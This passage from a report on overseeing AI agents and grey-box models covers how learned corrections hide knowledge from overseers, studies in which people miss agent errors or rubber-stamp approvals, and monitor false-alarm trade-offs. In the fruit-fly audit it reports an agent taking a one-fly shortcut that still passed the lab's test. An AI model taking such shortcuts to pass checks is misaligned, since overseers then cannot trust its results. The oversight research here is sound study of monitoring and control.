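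Another commenter called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours. In March 2024, davidad noted on the draft that it was largely out of date. The Safeguarded AI programme has kept the idea of reviewable models. Ammann plans software that preserves abandoned versions of a model and identifies the constraint that conflicting changes violate. She expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as AI systems write more of the proofs, so the programme also wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions.

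Other proposals would let software find the readable form. *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a world model with no agent attached. A program would compress a large amount of data into the shortest possible description in a language people can read, such as Python. The hope is that this description will consist of simple steps that build on each other, because the world has that structure. The agenda estimates that this would take three to five years, but it has only preliminary ideas for one of its three main subproblems, how to sort raw data into suitable examples.

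*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent learns a predictive model and also builds a symbolic summary of it that people and verification software can analyse. The summary would be easier to inspect than the whole model, but anything it left out would remain hidden. An overseer would therefore need a reliable limit on how far the summary's predictions can differ from the full model's.

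### What the learned part hides

Some of a grey-box agent's knowledge is hidden from its overseer. In Holtman's design, nearly all of the agent's knowledge is hidden, because L contains everything the agent has learned about the world. The braking model starts with much less in its learned part, but that part can grow.

Suppose engineers lock μ at 0.70 and t at 0.12 seconds, so that only the residual can change. The vehicle first drives on dry roads. It then learns a correction for wet roads, where the true friction is 0.50, and another for snow, where it is 0.30. For stops from 10 m/s, the predictions are as follows:

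| Road | Predicted distance | From the locked formula | From the residual | Residual's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8.5 m | 8.5 m | 0 m | 0% |
| Wet | 11.4 m | 8.5 m | 2.9 m | 26% |
| Snow | 18.2 m | 8.5 m | 9.7 m | 53% |

Every prediction is correct and the formula is still readable, but on snow, more than half of the predicted distance comes from the learned part, which nobody can read. This happened because the lock left the agent no other way to correct its predictions. When engineers lock more of a model, the learned part has to make more of the corrections.

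One remedy is to treat every learned correction as a sign that a named part is missing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) sets such a rule for agents that play ARC-AGI-3 games with a program as their world model. An agent may patch the way its program displays the game, but must treat each patch as temporary and as evidence that the model lacks a real mechanism, object or hidden variable. The vehicle's engineers could similarly limit the residual to 20% of any prediction. When the vehicle first met a wet road, they would have to add a variable for the road surface. Until they did, the vehicle would either predict its stops badly or have to use its backup controller.

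A limit on the size of the residual r would not catch every dangerous correction. At 5 m/s on a dry road, a residual of −0.3 metres is well within the 20% limit, but it would repeat the wrongly repaired model's error of predicting a stop just short of a wall that the vehicle would hit. The rule that r can never be negative would prevent this error, but the engineers could write it only because they already knew which direction was dangerous.

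## Whether people can use what a grey-box system shows them

Engineers can name a constant, lock it and limit the learned correction beside it. These measures protect people only if someone notices that a value is wrong and can act in time.

### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, sets out four conditions for effective oversight of AI agents. Overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over its behaviour, and step in early enough to matter.

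To prevent a crash when the braking vehicle is on a wet road but its model still assumes a dry one, a supervising engineer has to know that the formula has no term for rain, see that the model predicts a stop in 8.5 metres, and have a working brake. The engineer also has to act in time, which is the hardest condition to meet. From 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 11.4 metres to stop on the wet road. If the engineer takes two seconds to read the display and brake, the vehicle covers another 20 metres first, so the engineer has to start at least 31.4 metres before the wall. An automatic module that had the correct friction value and checked ten times a second could wait until 12.4 metres before the wall.

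A readable model can help with the first two conditions, but it doesn't give overseers a way to stop the agent or extra time. According to Passi and Singh, the first two are also the ones that builders neglect, partly because a confirmation prompt takes less design work than a clear record of the agent's actions.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, terms that many regulations use interchangeably. Control works before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight mostly consists of setting policy or reviewing past events, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage and discourage further failures. A rule that keeps the vehicle's residual from going negative is control, while a monthly review of its revisions is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, as when an alarm prompts an operator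 to brake.

People can control a system only if they can define its limits in advance or judge each case quickly enough. Engineers set limits in advance for fuel injector pumps because the pumps work too fast for anyone to supervise. When nobody can define the limits, designers often add a person to approve the system's decisions. Manheim and Homewood warn that this can be "a veneer of human oversight" if the person's job is to confirm what the software has already decided.

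Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight works without clearly defining what oversight requires, and leaves that definition to standards bodies. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that measure, appointing an overseer who cannot find the errors achieves nothing.

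### Seeing a model and finding its errors

Most of the evidence on whether people find errors comes from systems that are not grey-box agents, so applying it to them takes some inference. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the closest match. It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. This was a very simple grey-box model, since its designers had chosen the inputs and linear form and a program had fitted most of the numbers, but it predicted prices, not the results of actions.

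The first experiment divided 1,250 people recruited online into five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw the same predictions for the same apartments, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. After ten practice apartments, the people with a model went through 12 new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

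The experimenters had invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. People who could see the coefficients had the cause of the error on their screens, but their estimates stayed closer to the wrong price than those of people who saw only the prediction. The same team got the same result in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

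People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they could understand the model, but they were worse at noticing when its answer made no sense. The effect may be limited to extreme cases. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's predicted price.

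The last two experiments suggest that the visible coefficients had drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself. When people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, those with visible coefficients corrected the large error better than in the earlier experiments. When people saw an on-screen notice that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of visible coefficients essentially disappeared.

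For the braking vehicle, this would mean asking the engineer to estimate the stopping distance before seeing the model's answer, and pointing out that it is raining. Constantly displaying μ, t and r might make things worse. An engineer who knows about brakes could do better than these participants, who were laypeople and had no way to investigate a price they doubted.

Similar problems occur when people check what an agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps. In the first, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for young visitors and estimated it. Only three people noticed,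 and none of them found the correct answer.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the braking formula, recognising it as correct physics and not checking whether the fitted friction value is masking a delay.

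For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Faster, more confident checking is dangerous if it isn't much more accurate, though with only 12 participants these estimates are imprecise.

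Users may also miss errors because they are not looking for them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a blocked action. Many who used OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, did not notice the errors.

### Three kinds of oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine analyses. The fieldwork covers three practices: auditing an agent's work after it has finished, monitoring the work while it is under way, and steering the agent with instructions and limits set beforehand.

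An audit uncovered an error in an agent's work on a task about fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its final numbers were close enough to the correct ones to pass the laboratory's test. But the researchers went through the record and found that the agent had used a single fly to represent all the others. By luck, that fly's speed was near the average. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

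The audit caught what a check of the output had missed, but only after the run. Records of a run can also be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which the five agents of the Magentic-One system exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An audit can also come too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent from the company Lovable that wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The check shipped in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed the error.

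People monitoring an agent need signs they can read quickly. In another task, the agent had to decide from video data when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two curves did not alternate, something had gone wrong before the classification. The classification rule was just as easy to see, since it was a line across a graph of leg speed, with "on the ground" below 20 and "moving" above it. A trained classifier might also have been valid, but the researcher could not have inspected its rule this way.

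The plot could still fail to show an important error. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that passes data between them without allowing for this can attach every label to the neighbouring video frame. The plot would still look right, because the legs would still alternate and the threshold would still be 20.

This case resembles oversight of a grey-box model because it combines a rule that people can read with calculations they mostly do not follow. The rule was correct, but the agent passed data to it incorrectly, so an overseer who checked only the rule would have approved the analysis. But the laboratory did not watch its agents continuously, so the plot is better evidence of what a monitor could look for than of how well people monitor in practice.

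The researchers disagreed about how much to tell the agent when steering it. A short prompt gave it the goal, the data and the required output, and a long one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one used more computation and so cost more. The project's supervisor worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show little about the agent's own ability.

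Long instructions can prevent mistakes that scientists foresee, such as using one fly for the whole group. Short ones leave more of the method to the agent, which makes its wrong assumptions easier to spot. Neither prevents a mistake that nobody has thought of. Passi and Singh describe individual cases without counting how many errors each practice caught or missed, so the fieldwork cannot show which practice deserves the most effort.

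### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Testing whether they catch a planted dangerous command is more informative. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's data, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, while a program that screens the agent's commands blocked 89%. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands near the start of a session but 5% after more than 50 requests.

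The figures come from a company that was arguing for its screening program. The testers also worked in isolated environments, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But the isolation would not explain why they became less careful as the requests went on.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. According to Blockchain News, which summarised another Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. The data do not show how many of the interruptions were necessary,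 or how much trouble the users missed.

None of these agents showed its user a grey-box model. If the pattern carries over, users will soon approve everything from an agent that asks for approval every time it adjusts μ by 0.01. Presenting a few larger revisions, each with its consequences for the next task, would be better. People do seem to give plans more thought, although a user may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found an error.

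### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that raises an alarm only when something seems wrong saves people from checking every step. But if faults are rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor is accurate.

A hypothetical fleet of delivery robots makes 100,000 runs. Each robot uses a betting monitor like that of Kurečka and colleagues, which limits the chance of a false alarm during a run with a correct model. In this example, the monitor also detects 95% of wrong models, and false alarms are as frequent as the limit allows.

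| Runs with a wrong model | Limit on false alarms per run | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

In the first row, 84% of alarms are false, although the monitor is wrong about only 5% of the correct models, because there are 99 times as many correct models as wrong ones. The stricter limit in the second row helps a lot. In the third row, engineers have improved the models so that only one run in a thousand goes wrong, which makes an alarm much less likely to be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, people spend almost two hours for every wrong model they find.

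False alarms also use up reviewers' attention, so the monitor that detects the most errors may not be the best one for people to work with. Suppose the 4,950 false alarms in the first row tired reviewers so much that they dismissed four out of five true alarms. They would then correct 190 models. A less sensitive monitor might detect only 700 wrong models but raise so few false alarms that reviewers acted on nine out of ten true ones. They would then correct 630.

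Too few alarms can also be a problem, because an overseer who relies on a monitor may stop looking for whatever its features cannot represent. The commentary on Anthropic's data cites a 1999 flight-simulation experiment in which people with an automated warning aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, compared with 3% for people without the aid.

### Ranking alerts by their value

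*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes software that watches an army unit's plan and warns its commander about problems. Because the commander's attention is limited, the software distinguishes the value of a piece of information from the value of an alert about it. Information is valuable if it could improve a decision, but an alert must also be worth the interruption, so news that would matter to an idle commander may not justify disturbing a busy one. An alert about old information can still be valuable if the commander has probably forgotten it and is about to need it.

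The software cannot observe what the commander is thinking, so it estimates this from the alerts it has already given. By default, it assumes people remember an alert for 12 minutes, and it waits at least 90 seconds before repeating a warning about the same hostile force. It does not flag a unit until it is 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position. Users can change these settings, which can also vary by mission. Every alert gets one of four priorities, and the highest is mostly for threats to life.

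The developers tested the system in a detailed 90-minute battle simulation with more than 45,000 incoming events. The battalion version produced 73 alerts, about one every 74 seconds. In one case, a company's software reported that a platoon was a kilometre away from its planned route. Seven minutes later, both the company's and the battalion's software warned that the platoon had come close to another friendly unit and that the two might fire on each other.

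According to the developers and their military experts, the system reported every important situation, and fewer than 10% of its alerts were not worth giving. For comparison, Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an accurate alert may not be worth an interruption. Wilkins and colleagues had no data on how many unwanted alerts a commander would tolerate, and the reported results do not show whether the alerts led to better decisions.

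This system was closer to a white box than a grey one, because people had written both the plans and the rules for ranking alerts. It used the plan to identify which deviations mattered, much as PLANEX identified which facts the rest of Shakey's plan needed. The named parts of a grey-box model could similarly help software identify important revisions. The software could compare the predicted stops with and without a proposed revision, and alert the engineer only if the revision would change where the vehicle has to brake. Duan and colleagues' program for predicting which errors an agent will not fix by itself could filter the alerts further.
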